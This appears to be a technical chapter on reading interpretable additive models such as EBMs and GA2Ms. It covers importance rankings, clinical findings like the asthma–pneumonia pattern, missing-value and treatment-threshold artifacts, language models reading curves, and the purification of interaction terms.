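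These measures can disagree completely. The next table shows an invented model in which each feature is a yes-or-no question and "yes" always raises the score.

| Feature | Share of patients with "yes" | Contribution for yes / no | Mean absolute contribution | Variance | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immune disorder | 1% | +2.97 / −0.03 | 0.06 | 0.089 | 3.0 |
| Smoking | 50% | +0.20 / −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.4 |
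| Obesity, recorded once | 50% | +0.25 / −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.5 |
| Obesity, each of two identical columns | 50% | +0.125 / −0.125 | 0.125 | 0.016 | 0.25 |

The immune disorder multiplies a patient's odds by 20 and smoking multiplies them by 1.5. Yet smoking is more than three times as important by the usual measure, the mean absolute contribution, because the 99% of patients without the disorder get a contribution close to zero for it. The disorder ranks higher by variance or range. Importance scores also depend on the group of cases as well as the model. If a specialist clinic where 30% of patients have the disorder used the same model and centred it on its own patients, the disorder's mean absolute contribution would rise from 0.06 to 1.26.

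The last two rows show how duplicated information affects the ranking. Obesity ranks above smoking when it is recorded once. If the database contains the same answer twice and the training algorithm divides the effect equally, each copy ranks below smoking, although the predictions are the same. Adding the two contributions for each patient before averaging restores the original importance of 0.25. The algorithm may also divide the effect unequally. Zhang and colleagues discuss a training method that penalizes overlap between terms and so uses only one of two identical features, chosen arbitrarily, which would leave the other with an importance of zero.

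Importance scores also have no sign, so they don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the model's score. The usual ranking lists pair terms separately from their features. Caruana and colleagues mention other measures, such as the loss of accuracy when a term is removed. They think no single measure is best and found that a combination worked well.

### Do several rankings help?

In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) studied how practitioners use these rankings. They first interviewed ten people who build machine-learning models. All ten used the mean-absolute ranking somewhere in their work, though some could name its weaknesses. Seven of them then took part in a second study with two models, one predicting income from census records and the other predicting mortality from health surveys. The rankings were based on SHAP values, which equal the contributions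 in an additive model without pair terms, so such a model could produce similar rankings.

Each participant first saw the usual ranking with plots of the individual values, and then three more rankings. The first of these used the full range of a feature's values. The second used the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles, which ignores extreme cases. The third used the share of cases in which the feature was among the top three.

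The ranking changed considerably depending on how importance was measured. In the income model, capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because of a few extreme cases. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute value but was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a lower mean absolute value than capital gain (0.43 against 0.73) but were among the top three for 34% of people.

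Five of the seven participants looked for features whose rank differed between rankings and investigated them further. One traced the high average for capital gain to outliers. The top-three ranking led another to check the blood pressure data and find a group of people with diastolic readings below 20, which are probably errors or missing values. Participants also became less sure that they understood the model, and one said, "Now I'm a little hesitant". Several worried that comparing rankings would take too much time.

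Okeson and colleagues count the added doubt as a success because the first answers had relied on a few top features. That seems reasonable, but they did not measure whether anyone's understanding had improved. Everyone also saw the single ranking first, so some of the doubt may have come from spending longer with the same model. The study does show that the extra rankings can lead people to specific problems in the data. The plots in the first round already contained much of the same information, but it had not stood out.

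### Irregular terms and simpler shapes

A ranking shortens the list of plots, but each plot may still be hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the pair terms of EBMs and similar models often have such irregular contours and sharp local changes that nobody can compare them with expert knowledge. His bivariate additive model (BAM) is a GA2M in which every term has the same simple shape, a single smooth hill or valley over two features:

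contribution = a × exp(−d²/2)

Here a is the height, which is negative for a valley, and d is the distance from the centre measured in widths. The widths can differ in four directions and the whole shape can be rotated, so eight numbers describe each term, while an EBM heat map can have 4,096 numbers. The training algorithm also chooses each term's pair of features. It starts with a weighted mixture of all features and gradually concentrates the weight on one feature per axis. Because the result depends on the random starting point, Koike trains each model ten times and keeps the one that fits the training data best.

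A model of survival on the Titanic needs only three terms: a hill for women in first class, a valley for adults in third class, and a hill for women travelling without siblings or a spouse. For one passenger, these terms add 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097 to an intercept of −0.010, giving a score of about −1.92, which corresponds to a 13% chance of survival.

For the accuracy tests Koike used 15 terms:

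| Dataset and measure | EBM without pairs | BAM | EBM with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Californian house prices, error (lower is better) | 0.550 | 0.589 | 0.462 |
| Bicycle rentals, error | 99.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
| Wine quality, error | 0.698 | 0.721 | 0.667 |
| Titanic survival, AUC (higher is better) | 0.857 | 0.869 | 0.865 |
| Income, AUC | 0.928 | 0.912 | 0.929 |
| Diabetes, AUC | 0.829 | 0.824 | 0.831 |

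Koike describes BAM as comparable to standard GAMs and close to GA2Ms on some datasets. BAM was clearly better than the EBM without pairs on bicycle rentals, where interactions are strong, and slightly worse on four of the other datasets. Its lead on the Titanic data was much smaller than the variation between test runs. Its error was 34% higher than that of the EBM with pairs for bicycles and 27% higher for houses. But that EBM had many more terms. Koike allowed it five pairs per feature, so with 13 bicycle features it could have 78 plots to BAM's 15. He did not test an EBM limited to 15 plots, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from BAM's simpler shapes and how much from its having fewer of them.

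Simple shapes lose detail as well as accuracy. Because each side of a hill has its own width, a single term can rise and then stay nearly level across the rest of the data, much as the risk does with age in the pneumonia model. But it can't also show smaller details on the way up, such as the jumps at 67 and 86. Those would disappear unless the model used extra terms, which the reader would have to add up. The only evidence for readability is Koike's own comparison of the pictures, as he ran no test with users. BAM looks most useful where a rough account of the main patterns is enough, such as finding which pair of sensors in a factory is linked to a fault. For checking a dataset, the irregular curve with its error bars and case counts is probably better, since a small jump or dip may be the only visible sign of a problem.

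## What have these displays revealed about models and their data?

An unexpected dip or jump in a response curve can come from the fitting method, from how the data were recorded, or from what happened to the people in the dataset. The plot may look the same in each case, so identifying the cause usually requires other evidence. The best-known example is the asthma term in the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues.

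### Asthma and pneumonia

The dataset covers 14,199 hospital patients with pneumonia, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. Caruana and colleagues held back 4,352 of the patients to test the models. The 46 features include medical history, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. The GA2M ranked patients by risk most accurately, with an AUC of 0.857. The GAM without pairwise terms reached 0.854, boosted trees 0.849, random forests (which average many large decision trees) 0.846 and logistic regression 0.843. The differences are small, but the GA2M and GAM, which are readable, were at least as accurate as the other models.

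In the GA2M, a history of asthma lowers the predicted risk of death, although doctors consider asthma a serious danger for someone with pneumonia. The same pattern had appeared two decades earlier, in a mid-1990s research project that used pneumonia records to predict which patients needed a hospital bed and which could safely stay at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate system that learned readable rules produced the rule that asthma lowers risk. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same thing, and worried that they might have learned other patterns that nobody could see. They chose logistic regression for the planned trial. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

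According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually admitted asthmatics with pneumonia directly to intensive care, and this worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The explanation came from the project's doctors, as Caruana (2017) describes in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. When the team asked them about the rule at the next project meeting, they said it was probably a true pattern in the data and suggested that asthmatics also pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner.

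The pattern appeared in the rule learner, logistic regression and the GA2M, so it does not come from one fitting method. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzes the same records and also reports that the pattern does not depend on the type of model. It estimates that asthma is associated with about 20% lower odds of death, a difference of about 0.22 in log-odds. The asthma term therefore reflects a real difference in these patients' outcomes.

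The explanation has weaker support because it rests on the doctors' judgement, and none of these accounts compares asthmatics who went to intensive care with those who did not. Selection could also have contributed. Everyone in the dataset was a hospital inpatient, and if hospitals admitted asthmatics with milder pneumonia than other patients, the asthmatics would have died less often even with identical treatment.

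Caruana points out that whether the asthma term is right depends on how the model is used. An insurer predicting how many patients will die under current care should keep the term. A hospital using the score to decide whom to send home would need to correct it first, because otherwise it might withdraw the care that made the risk low.

The GA2M also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana adds heart disease. Lengerich and colleagues report odds 18% lower for lung disease and more than 30% lower for chest pain. The 1990s team had missed the patterns for chest pain and heart disease because its rule-based system never learned rules about them. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, like the asthmatics, received earlier and more aggressive care, but they base this only on the analogy with asthma and call for further investigation.

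### Three patients and the limits of explanation

The second model in the 2015 paper predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days of going home, which 8.9% of patients did. Caruana and colleagues trained it on 195,901 patients with 3,956 features each and tested it on 100,823 patients from the following year. Its AUC was 0.783, practically the same as that of boosted trees. The model has more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to examine them all, so the researchers looked at individual patients. The table lists the six largest contributions for each of two patients whose predicted risk was about 93%.

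| Patient 1 | Contribution | Patient 2 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hospital stays in total | +0.31 | Prednisone (suppresses the immune system) | +0.33 |
| 19 stays in the last 12 months | +0.30 | Etoposide (cancer drug) | +0.31 |
| 10 stays in the last 6 months | +0.28 | Mesna (used in chemotherapy) | +0.25 |
| 4 stays in the last 3 months | +0.21 | Doxorubicin (cancer drug) | +0.25 |
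| Amoxicillin (antibiotic) | +0.20 | Dexamethasone (suppresses the immune system) | +0.21 |
| Verapamil (for blood pressure and angina) | +0.19 | Ondansetron (for nausea from chemotherapy) | +0.18 |

Caruana and colleagues infer that the first patient has a stubborn infection and probably heart disease, and that the second has a cancer that may not be responding to treatment. For a third patient, whose risk was an ordinary 8.7%, the largest contribution was only +0.07.

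The contributions describe the model exactly, but the table shows only some of them. Going from the base rate of 8.9% to 93% takes a rise of about 4.9 in log-odds. The six terms listed for either patient add up to only about 1.5, so more than two-thirds of the rise comes from terms outside the table. The first four rows for patient 1 also overlap, because a stay last month counts in all four.

The medical explanations are the experts' own inference. Caruana and colleagues stress that the model has learned only that high doses of these drugs go with a high risk of readmission, not why the patients received them or whether the drugs worked. The same caution applies to a curve they mention in passing, where a few recent outpatient visits raise the predicted risk but 100 to 200 visits in a year lower it. They attribute the lower risk to regular care, since many of these patients come in once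 or twice a week for dialysis.

Caruana and colleagues end with a general warning against reading the curves as causal. Adding or removing features and retraining would change some of the remaining curves. A detail such as the jump in pneumonia risk at age 67 could come from overfitting, from correlation or interaction with other features, or from something the dataset doesn't record. It could also be real, since many patients in the 1990s had retired at about 65, which may have changed how active they were, what insurance they had and how soon they saw a doctor. Caruana and colleagues have no retirement data to test this, and say that the curves mainly raise questions for further analysis.

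### Missing values

Some odd shapes come from how a hospital keeps its records. In the pneumonia data, most patients have a value of zero for blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. Zero means that nobody measured it or that someone assumed it was normal. The model gives these patients a negative contribution. Caruana and colleagues suggest this is because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy. If so, the contribution at zero reflects a doctor's impression of the patient.

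The same coding left the gap in the middle of the heart-rate curve. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) reports that 91% of patients have a heart rate recorded as zero, which contributes −0.04. The model assigns +0.22 to the whole gap, from 38 to 125, because it fills the gap from the dangerous rates on either side. If a hospital started entering normal heart rates, the model would give a patient with a healthy 80 beats per minute 30% higher odds of death than one recorded as zero. Testing the model's accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because the test patients' records use the same code. The evidence for the gap is strong, since anyone can confirm it by looking at the column. According to Chen and colleagues, earlier users of the data had not noticed it.

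Analysts often fill in missing values with the feature's average. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, found the effect of this in the MIMIC-II records of 24,508 intensive-care patients, 12% of whom died. One feature, the P/F ratio, measures how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Low values are dangerous and values around 1,000 are healthy. The EBM's risk curve falls as the ratio rises, as expected, but it also has a sharp, narrow drop at 332, the average filled in for patients without a measurement.

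Chen and colleagues, who worked with the same database, give the average as 323.6 and report that 60% of patients had no measurement. Doctors can pinch a fingertip and watch how quickly the colour returns, and if it returns quickly they don't measure the ratio. Filling in the average therefore put a large group of fairly healthy patients in the middle of a range where measured patients were seriously ill. The drop's position at the average is good evidence that it comes from how the data were prepared. The explanation for the missing measurements comes from clinical practice, though the low risk of the unmeasured patients fits it.

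In Chang and colleagues' comparison, a spline could not fit such a narrow drop. Its curve bent downwards over the whole range from 300 to 600 and so understated the risk of patients in that range. Its AUC was 0.828, against 0.834 for the EBM, a difference too small to reveal the problem. The EBM's sharper curve is also risky, because a patient whose measured ratio really is 323 gets the low score of patients whose ratio was not measured. Redrawing the curve can't separate the two groups, because they have the same value, so Chen and colleagues recommend coding missing values separately, for example as −1.

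They also built a detector for this problem, which checks whether each feature's curve bends unusually sharply in the bin that contains the feature's average. It flagged 4 of the 13 continuous features in MIMIC-II, including heart rate, where the researchers had overlooked a small spike. A flag only means that replacing missing values with the average may be harmful, and someone still has to find out which patients produced the spike.

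More sophisticated ways of filling in values did not solve the problem. Chen and colleagues tried two popular methods that estimate each missing value from the patient's other features. Both filled in P/F ratios well below 1,000, although the missing values probably belonged to patients with healthy lungs. This lowered the predicted risk for truly ill patients with ratios from 0 to about 800, a wider range than the simple average had affected. This explanation assumes that the unmeasured ratios were normal, which no measurement can now confirm.

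An additive model can also be trained to predict which entries will be missing. Chen and colleagues' EBM predicted missing sodium entries almost perfectly (AUC 0.98). The contribution of bilirubin, a substance measured in liver tests, was −0.4 at every recorded value and averaged +0.93 when bilirubin was missing, so only the presence of a result mattered, not the level. Hospitals order blood tests in panels. The comprehensive panel includes both substances, while the basic one includes sodium but not bilirubin, so a patient with a bilirubin result also has a sodium result. A patient with a sodium result may have no bilirubin result, and missing bilirubin entries were much harder to predict (AUC 0.73). This finding describes the hospital's testing routine, and the known contents of the panels support it.

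Chen and colleagues also use the curves to test whether values are missing purely by chance. If they are, patients without a value should have an average risk, and the contribution for "missing" should be close to zero. On artificial datasets with 20% or 30% of ages missing by chance, this test gave a false alarm in 0.5% of cases, compared with 5.5–7% for a standard test. But when other features affected whether an age was missing, it failed to detect this in about 11% of cases, while the standard test detected it in all of them.

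### Treatment thresholds

Doctors' treatment decisions can also affect the shape of a curve. Suppose patients just below a treatment threshold have a 12% risk of dying, and treatment would halve it. Patients just above the threshold are slightly sicker, but because they get the treatment, their risk is only about 6%. If the model's inputs don't include who was treated, its risk curve will drop at the threshold.

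Chang and colleagues attribute the dips near 175, 200 and 225 in the MIMIC-II systolic blood pressure curve to doctors using these numbers as treatment thresholds, but they did not compare the dips with treatment records. In one of their own experiments, they kept the real patients' features and replaced the outcomes with artificial ones from a model whose blood pressure curve was smooth. Tree-based models still showed a drop at 175 and an abrupt jump at 225, so at least two of the three dips could come from the fitting method.

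To look for further evidence, Lengerich and colleagues first simulated eight combinations of treatment benefit and doctors' behaviour. Strictly followed treatment thresholds could produce sudden steps in the risk curve, while loosely followed ones could make risk rise and then fall, forming a hump. The simulations show that treatment can create such shapes, but not that it created any particular one.

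They then wrote two tests to search real curves for these shapes. To check for a step, the software replaces it with a short straight line and computes

T = log-likelihood with the step − log-likelihood with the line

where the log-likelihood measures how well the model fits the observed outcomes. A large T favours the step. The other test looks for places where a curve changes direction from rising to falling. It ignores changes from falling to rising, because many measurements have a healthy middle range with higher risk on both sides.

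The researchers applied the approach to three versions of the MIMIC database, all from one hospital, each with 24,509 to 76,540 hospitalizations. In all three, the risk of death rises as blood sodium climbs above the healthy range of 135–145, but falls above 150. Patients above 155 have a lower predicted risk than patients at 145. In the newest version, the risk for creatinine, a marker of kidney trouble, peaks at moderately raised levels of 3–5 and falls sharply at higher ones.

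For sodium and creatinine, Lengerich and colleagues checked the treatment records in the newest version. Doctors gave more water and electrolytes to patients with sodium above about 150. Use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at creatinine levels of 3 and 6. These records are better evidence than the shape of a curve because they are independent of it. The match for creatinine is only partial, though, since the first rise in dialysis comes at the start of the riskiest range. The records also cannot show what would have happened to the same patients without treatment.

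Other changes have less evidence behind them. Risk rose much less steeply with blood urea nitrogen in the newer data, and jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 faded, although one at 80 remained. Lengerich and colleagues credit better clinical practice, but changes in the hospital's patients could also have altered the curves. They acknowledge that some jumps may come from sparse data and that only prospective studies could establish how thresholds affect patients.

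In *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes*, Bosschieter, Xu and colleagues (2023) also attribute jumps to treatment. They trained EBMs on data from 158,629 births at 20 hospitals in the north-western United States. In the model for early pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy, the curve for the mother's body mass index has several jumps that they describe as "presumably due to clinical interventions".

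Bosschieter and colleagues' most surprising result was that the mother's height ranked second in importance for shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulder gets stuck during birth. Taller women had a lower predicted risk. The researchers speculate that taller women may have wider pelvic openings, but note that height is also associated with social and economic background. The model had an AUC of 0.744 on hospitals that had supplied no training data, which supports its predictions as a whole but does not show why height matters. The researchers also checked how stable four of the curves were as the amount of data grew, but the height curve was not one of them.

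### Language models as readers

A large model may have hundreds of curves, and an odd shape can't be investigated until someone notices it. Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024), in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, tested whether a language model could do some of this reading. They converted each curve to text, as a list of intervals and heights, and gave the curves to the language model one at a time. The whole pneumonia model would have been too long for the version of GPT-4 they used, but each curve fitted easily.

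They started with tasks that have a definite answer, using 31 curves from six datasets:

| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the height of a curve at a given value | 3 of 75 | 64 of 75 |
| Recognize a curve that only rises or only falls | 2 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Find the largest jump | 9 of 31 | 27 of 31 |

GPT-4 also wrongly claimed that 9 of 50 other curves only rise or only fall, though most of them nearly do. Both models date from 2023, so newer ones may well make fewer mistakes.

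Bordt and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to look for anything surprising in the creatinine curve of the pneumonia model. It replied that the predicted risk drops above about 5.0 and again above about 10.4, although high creatinine is usually a bad sign. It suggested that there might be too few patients at those levels or that very ill patients might receive more aggressive care, and it noted the wide error bars. Lengerich and colleagues also describe the drop above 5 and favour the treatment explanation. A clinician rated GPT-4's answer as accurate and potentially useful, but this is one opinion about one curve, and the experiment gives no rate of false alarms. Readers can check the description of the curve against the model, but both explanations are hypotheses about the patients or the data.

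A language model might also ignore the curve and repeat what it learned in training. To test this, Bordt and colleagues swapped the values for men and women in a model of survival on the Titanic. GPT-4 followed the altered values, reported that being male raised the chance of survival and called this counterintuitive. It suggested confounding variables as the reason, but the actual reason was the swap. The researchers also turned all the curves upside down in a model that identifies a species of iris, using a dataset that was in GPT-4's training data, and its description again followed the altered curves. The published part of the answer recommended checking with an expert but did not mention that the description contradicted known facts about the flower. Bordt and colleagues call this evidence "far from conclusive" and say that experts must verify any explanation GPT-4 offers.

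More recent work has moved from reading curves to querying black-box models. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) reports a blinded test in which a language model could only submit cases to a model and see its predictions. The language model found deliberately planted flaws in 96% of runs, which amounts to 23 of only 24 flawed models because repeated runs on each gave the same result. A script written for the same purpose also found nearly all of the flaws. The language model's descriptions of the black boxes were more faithful than an additive imitation fitted by an analyst, but much longer, with a median of 128 terms against 42.

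The language model did far worse when its findings had to be true of patients as well as of the glass-box model. Only about one in nine of the unexpected relationships it listed held in later patients. That was twice the rate for randomly chosen pairs of features, but lower than the rate for a shorter list of the strongest candidates from an ordinary regression analysis.

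## Can the same model be drawn with different curves?

Searching for the cause of a dip or a jump makes sense only if the model has one definite curve, and a model with pair terms often does not. Its score can be divided among curves and heat maps in many ways that all give identical predictions, so we cannot use accuracy to choose between them.

The most harmless change is to add a constant to one curve and subtract it from another, which leaves every prediction the same. Centring the curves removes this freedom. In a model without pair terms, the centred curves are then unique unless some features determine others exactly. Pair terms allow many more ways to draw the same model, because a heat map can contain any effect that a single-feature curve can.

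### Moving effects between terms

Take an invented model whose score is 1 for patients who take both of two drugs and 0 for everyone else. If x₁ = 1 means that a patient takes the first drug and x₂ = 1 means the second, the formula is

f = x₁ × x₂

One way to draw this is as two flat curves and a heat map with a 1 in one cell and a 0 in the other three, so neither drug seems to do anything by itself.

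Now suppose all four combinations are equally common. The same model can then be written with an intercept of 0.25, a curve for each drug that steps from −0.25 to +0.25, and a heat map with +0.25 for patients on both drugs or neither and −0.25 for patients on just one. A patient on both gets 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1, and a patient on one gets 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, as before. But from its curve, each drug now appears to raise the score by 0.5.

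A third drawing gives each drug a full step of 1 and uses the heat map to subtract 1 from anyone who takes at least one of them. It looks as if each drug works alone and the second adds nothing. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2020) uses drawings like these to show how one function can support contradictory readings. The possible contradictions are unlimited because a drug's curve can have any shape, even a falling one, as long as the heat map cancels the difference.

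Centring the terms does not prevent any of this. In the first drawing, moving 0.25 into the intercept leaves the heat map with −0.25 in three cells and +0.75 in the fourth. Every term then averages zero, and both curves are still flat.

The problem also affects ordinary regression formulas. The score x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ can be read as two straight-line effects plus an interaction, or rewritten as (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − 1, which has only a pair term and a constant.

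### Purification

Lengerich and colleagues' remedy is to let a pair term keep only what single-feature curves cannot express. This gives a precise condition. If h(a, b) is the height of the heat map where x₁ = a and x₂ = b, and w(a, b) is the share of cases in that cell, a pure pair term satisfies

Σ w(a, b) h(a, b) = 0, summing over b, for every value a

Σ w(a, b) h(a, b) = 0, summing over a, for every value b

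This means that every row and every column of the map has a weighted average of zero, whereas centring requires only that the map as a whole does. Statisticians call the resulting division of the score the functional ANOVA decomposition. For a given set of weights, it leaves as little variance as possible in the pair terms, and it is unique unless the features are so dependent that some combinations never occur.

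For models built from trees, whose terms are tables of numbers, Lengerich and colleagues reach this form with a short algorithm:

1. Compute the weighted average of each row of the heat map, subtract it from the row, and add it to the first feature's curve at that value.
2. Do the same with the columns and the second feature's curve.
3. Repeat both steps until all the row and column averages are zero, because correcting the columns can unbalance the rows again.
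4. Centre the two curves and move their averages into the intercept.

Each step adds to one term exactly what it takes from another, so no prediction changes. If the model has terms that each combine three features, the algorithm first moves as much as it can from those terms into the pair terms.

In the two-drug model with equally common combinations, the row for patients not on the first drug contains 0 and 0, so it stays the same. The row for patients on the first drug contains 0 and 1, which average 0.5. Moving that average to the first drug's curve leaves −0.5 and +0.5 in the row. The columns now average −0.25 and +0.25, and moving these averages to the second drug's curve leaves the checkerboard of +0.25 and −0.25 from the second drawing.

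One pass is enough here, and Lengerich and colleagues prove that it is always enough when all cells have equal weight. They also offer a proof that each pass at least halves the remaining imbalance, but this looks too optimistic for strongly dependent features. When two evenly split yes-or-no features agree in 98% of cases, a pass can remove as little as 8% of the imbalance.

Purification can change how researchers describe an experiment as well as a fitted model. Lengerich and colleagues reconsider an earlier study that tested whether random forests detect interactions between genetic variants. Its simulated data came from the formulas on the left of this table. On the right are the same formulas after purification with equal weights:

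| Design | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Pair | Variant 1, purified | Variant 2, purified | Size of pair term, purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| One variant modifies the other | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Redundant | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Synergistic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

The "interaction only" design is the same as the two-drug model, and despite its name it has single-variant effects. The interaction is equally strong in all four designs. Lengerich and colleagues interpret the earlier study's results as showing that random forests find an interaction more easily when the variants involved also have strong individual effects. The results had seemed to show that forests are poor at learning interactions.

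Whether a model needs a pair term also depends on the scale on which its terms are added. The product of two positive features contains an interaction, but taking its logarithm removes the interaction by turning the product into a sum of one term per feature. Similarly, a pair term in a classifier is an interaction in log-odds, and it might be smaller or larger on another scale.

### The weights decide the curves

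Suppose now that 90% of patients take the second drug, still independently of the first, which half of them take. The formula is unchanged, but the row for patients on the first drug now has an average of 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The first drug's step grows from 0.5 to 0.9:

| | Pair term only, centred for equal weights | Purified, equal weights | Purified, 90% on second drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
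| First drug: no / yes | 0 / 0 | −0.25 / +0.25 | −0.45 / +0.45 |
| Second drug: no / yes | 0 / 0 | −0.25 / +0.25 | −0.45 / +0.05 |
| Pair: neither drug | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.45 |
| Pair: first drug only | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.45 |
| Pair: second drug only | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| Pair: both drugs | +0.75 | +0.25 | +0.05 |

All three columns describe the same function. In the last column, the first drug's step is the average change in score from switching its entry from 0 to 1, which affects only the 90% of patients who take the second drug. The importance ranking also differs between columns. The drugs have equal mean absolute contributions in the middle column, but in the last column the first drug's is 0.45 and the second's is 0.09, although the formula treats them alike.

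A purified curve therefore depends on both the model and the population used to purify it. Two hospitals could purify the same model on their own patients and publish curves with different shapes, without either making a mistake. Centring on different patients, by contrast, only moves a curve up or down.

Lengerich and colleagues think the weights should come from the true distribution of cases. Since this is seldom known, they tried three estimates: equal weights for all cells, the proportions in the training data, and a mixture of the two. With equal weights, an empty cell counts as much as a crowded one, so whatever value the trees happened to leave in the empty cell affects the curves. The training proportions avoid this but are noisy where cases are few. Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues (2024), in *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning*, also start from equal weights and note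 that real data may not be spread so evenly.

### Before and after on real data

The amount that purification moves depends on how the model was trained. Lengerich and colleagues compared EBMs, which add pair terms only after fitting the single-feature curves, with XGBoost restricted to trees at most two splits deep. Each path through such a tree tests at most two features, so the sum of the trees can be written as a GA2M, but XGBoost does not fit the curves before the pair terms.

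In models of death in intensive care, purification hardly changed the EBM's age curve but visibly changed XGBoost's. Blood urea nitrogen takes part in many interactions, and even the EBM's curve for it changed significantly. The curve's shape near a value of 50 depended on the choice of weights. Fitting in stages evidently reduces the problem without removing it. Hu, Nair and colleagues (2023) make the same point about their own staged method in *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework*. They purify afterwards by fitting two single-feature curves to each pair term's output and moving those curves out of the pair term.

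Some purified curves were rougher than the originals. Since the model had not changed, the roughness must already have been in the heat maps, where it is harder to see. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that tree-based models tend to estimate noisy interactions.

Before purification, an XGBoost model of Californian house prices had a heat map of latitude and longitude that placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this peak, which Lengerich and colleagues attribute to the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco. A point with San Francisco's longitude and Los Angeles's latitude lies in the sea, which may be why the peak appeared there. The model's prediction for that point is the same before and after purification.

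The paper's evidence on changes of sign is less clear. It comes from COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail decisions to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Many effects in an XGBoost model with one split per tree had the opposite sign to those in the EBMs and in the purified two-split model. But the one-split model has no pair terms and makes different predictions, so this comparison doesn't show that redrawing a single model can reverse a sign. The paper is also inconsistent about the weights. It first says they occasionally reverse a sign, then says they change only the strength of the effects. It shows the changes in graphs but doesn't give numbers for their size.

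### Does InterpretML purify by default?

The sources do not settle whether fitting an EBM includes purification. *Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction* (Van Ness, Bosschieter and colleagues, 2023) states that fitting "includes a crucial purification process". InterpretML's documentation page for *purify* describes a separate function. The user supplies a term and a weight for each cell, and the function returns the purified term, the curves it has removed and an intercept. The release notes reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, which run to July 2025, record that the function moved from a research folder to the public utilities in June 2024. They mention several other improvements to it, but none that makes it part of fitting.

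A published EBM may not have been purified. Anyone with the model can check, because it stores the height and training weight of every cell. If the weighted average of any row or column of a heat map clearly differs from zero, the pair term still contains part of a single-feature effect.

### What one curve hides

Purification makes the curve well defined, but the curve is still an average. If a feature raises the score in one half of the cases and lowers it equally in the other half, its purified curve is flat, and its entire contribution appears in a heat map. When a model has several strong interactions, as in the Christchurch model with four heat maps per feature, a reader has to add values from many plots to find a feature's contribution in a given case.

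*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes giving such a feature several curves instead. In a dataset of hourly bicycle rentals, demand on working days peaks at the morning and evening commute, while on days off it has one broad peak around midday. A GAM averages the two patterns. The proposed model, called a conditionally additive local model (CALM), draws both curves in one plot and uses whichever fits the day. At 8 a.m. the hour contributes +246 rentals on a working day and −122 on a day off. The general formula is

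g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ⁽ʳ⁾(xᵢ)

where r is the region that the case falls into, and each feature has its own set of regions, which depend on the other features. Within a region the feature has a single curve. The curves for one feature average zero jointly, not one by one, so the gap between them keeps its meaning.

To find the regions, the training procedure first fits a black box, by default XGBoost. For each feature, it measures how much the black box's response to that feature varies from case to case. Where the variation is large, a small decision tree divides the cases by other features, such as whether it is a working day, so that the response is more uniform within each group. By default the tree has at most two levels, which allows up to four curves per feature. The procedure keeps only the trees that clearly improve an additive imitation of the black box, then fits the curves to the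 real data by boosting.

Three artificial datasets show what this form can express. The figures are R², the share of the outcome's variance that each model explains:

| How the features interact | EBM without pairs | CALM | EBM with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature's curve switches with the sign of a second | 0.731 | 0.991 | 0.979 |
| One feature's curve switches with the signs of two others | 0.476 | 0.990 | 0.711 |
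| Two features combine in a smooth product | 0.531 | 0.958 | 0.972 |

In the second row, three features interact at once, which no set of pair terms can represent. In the third row, the CALM has to approximate a gradual change with four separate curves.

Results on real data were less favourable. On 24 datasets, the CALM was more accurate than an EBM without pairs on 11 and about level on 13. Against an EBM with pairs, it was ahead on 1, level on 12 and behind on 11, but it was smaller, with about 8 extra curves on average where the EBM with pairs had about 15 heat maps. In a user study, 25 people correctly answered 54% of questions about the effect of the hour from CALM plots, compared with 34% from a GA2M's curve and heat maps. The study did not balance the order of the displays or the datasets, so part of the difference may have another cause.

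The plots also need a dotted line wherever changing one feature switches the curves of others. In the bicycle model, temperature and year have separate curves for the hours up to 6 a.m. and from 7 a.m. Moving the hour from 6 to 7 therefore switches those curves and adds between 36 and 334 rentals that the hour's own curve does not show. No curves switch between 8 and 10 a.m., so the prediction changes by exactly −353 on working days and +134 on days off.

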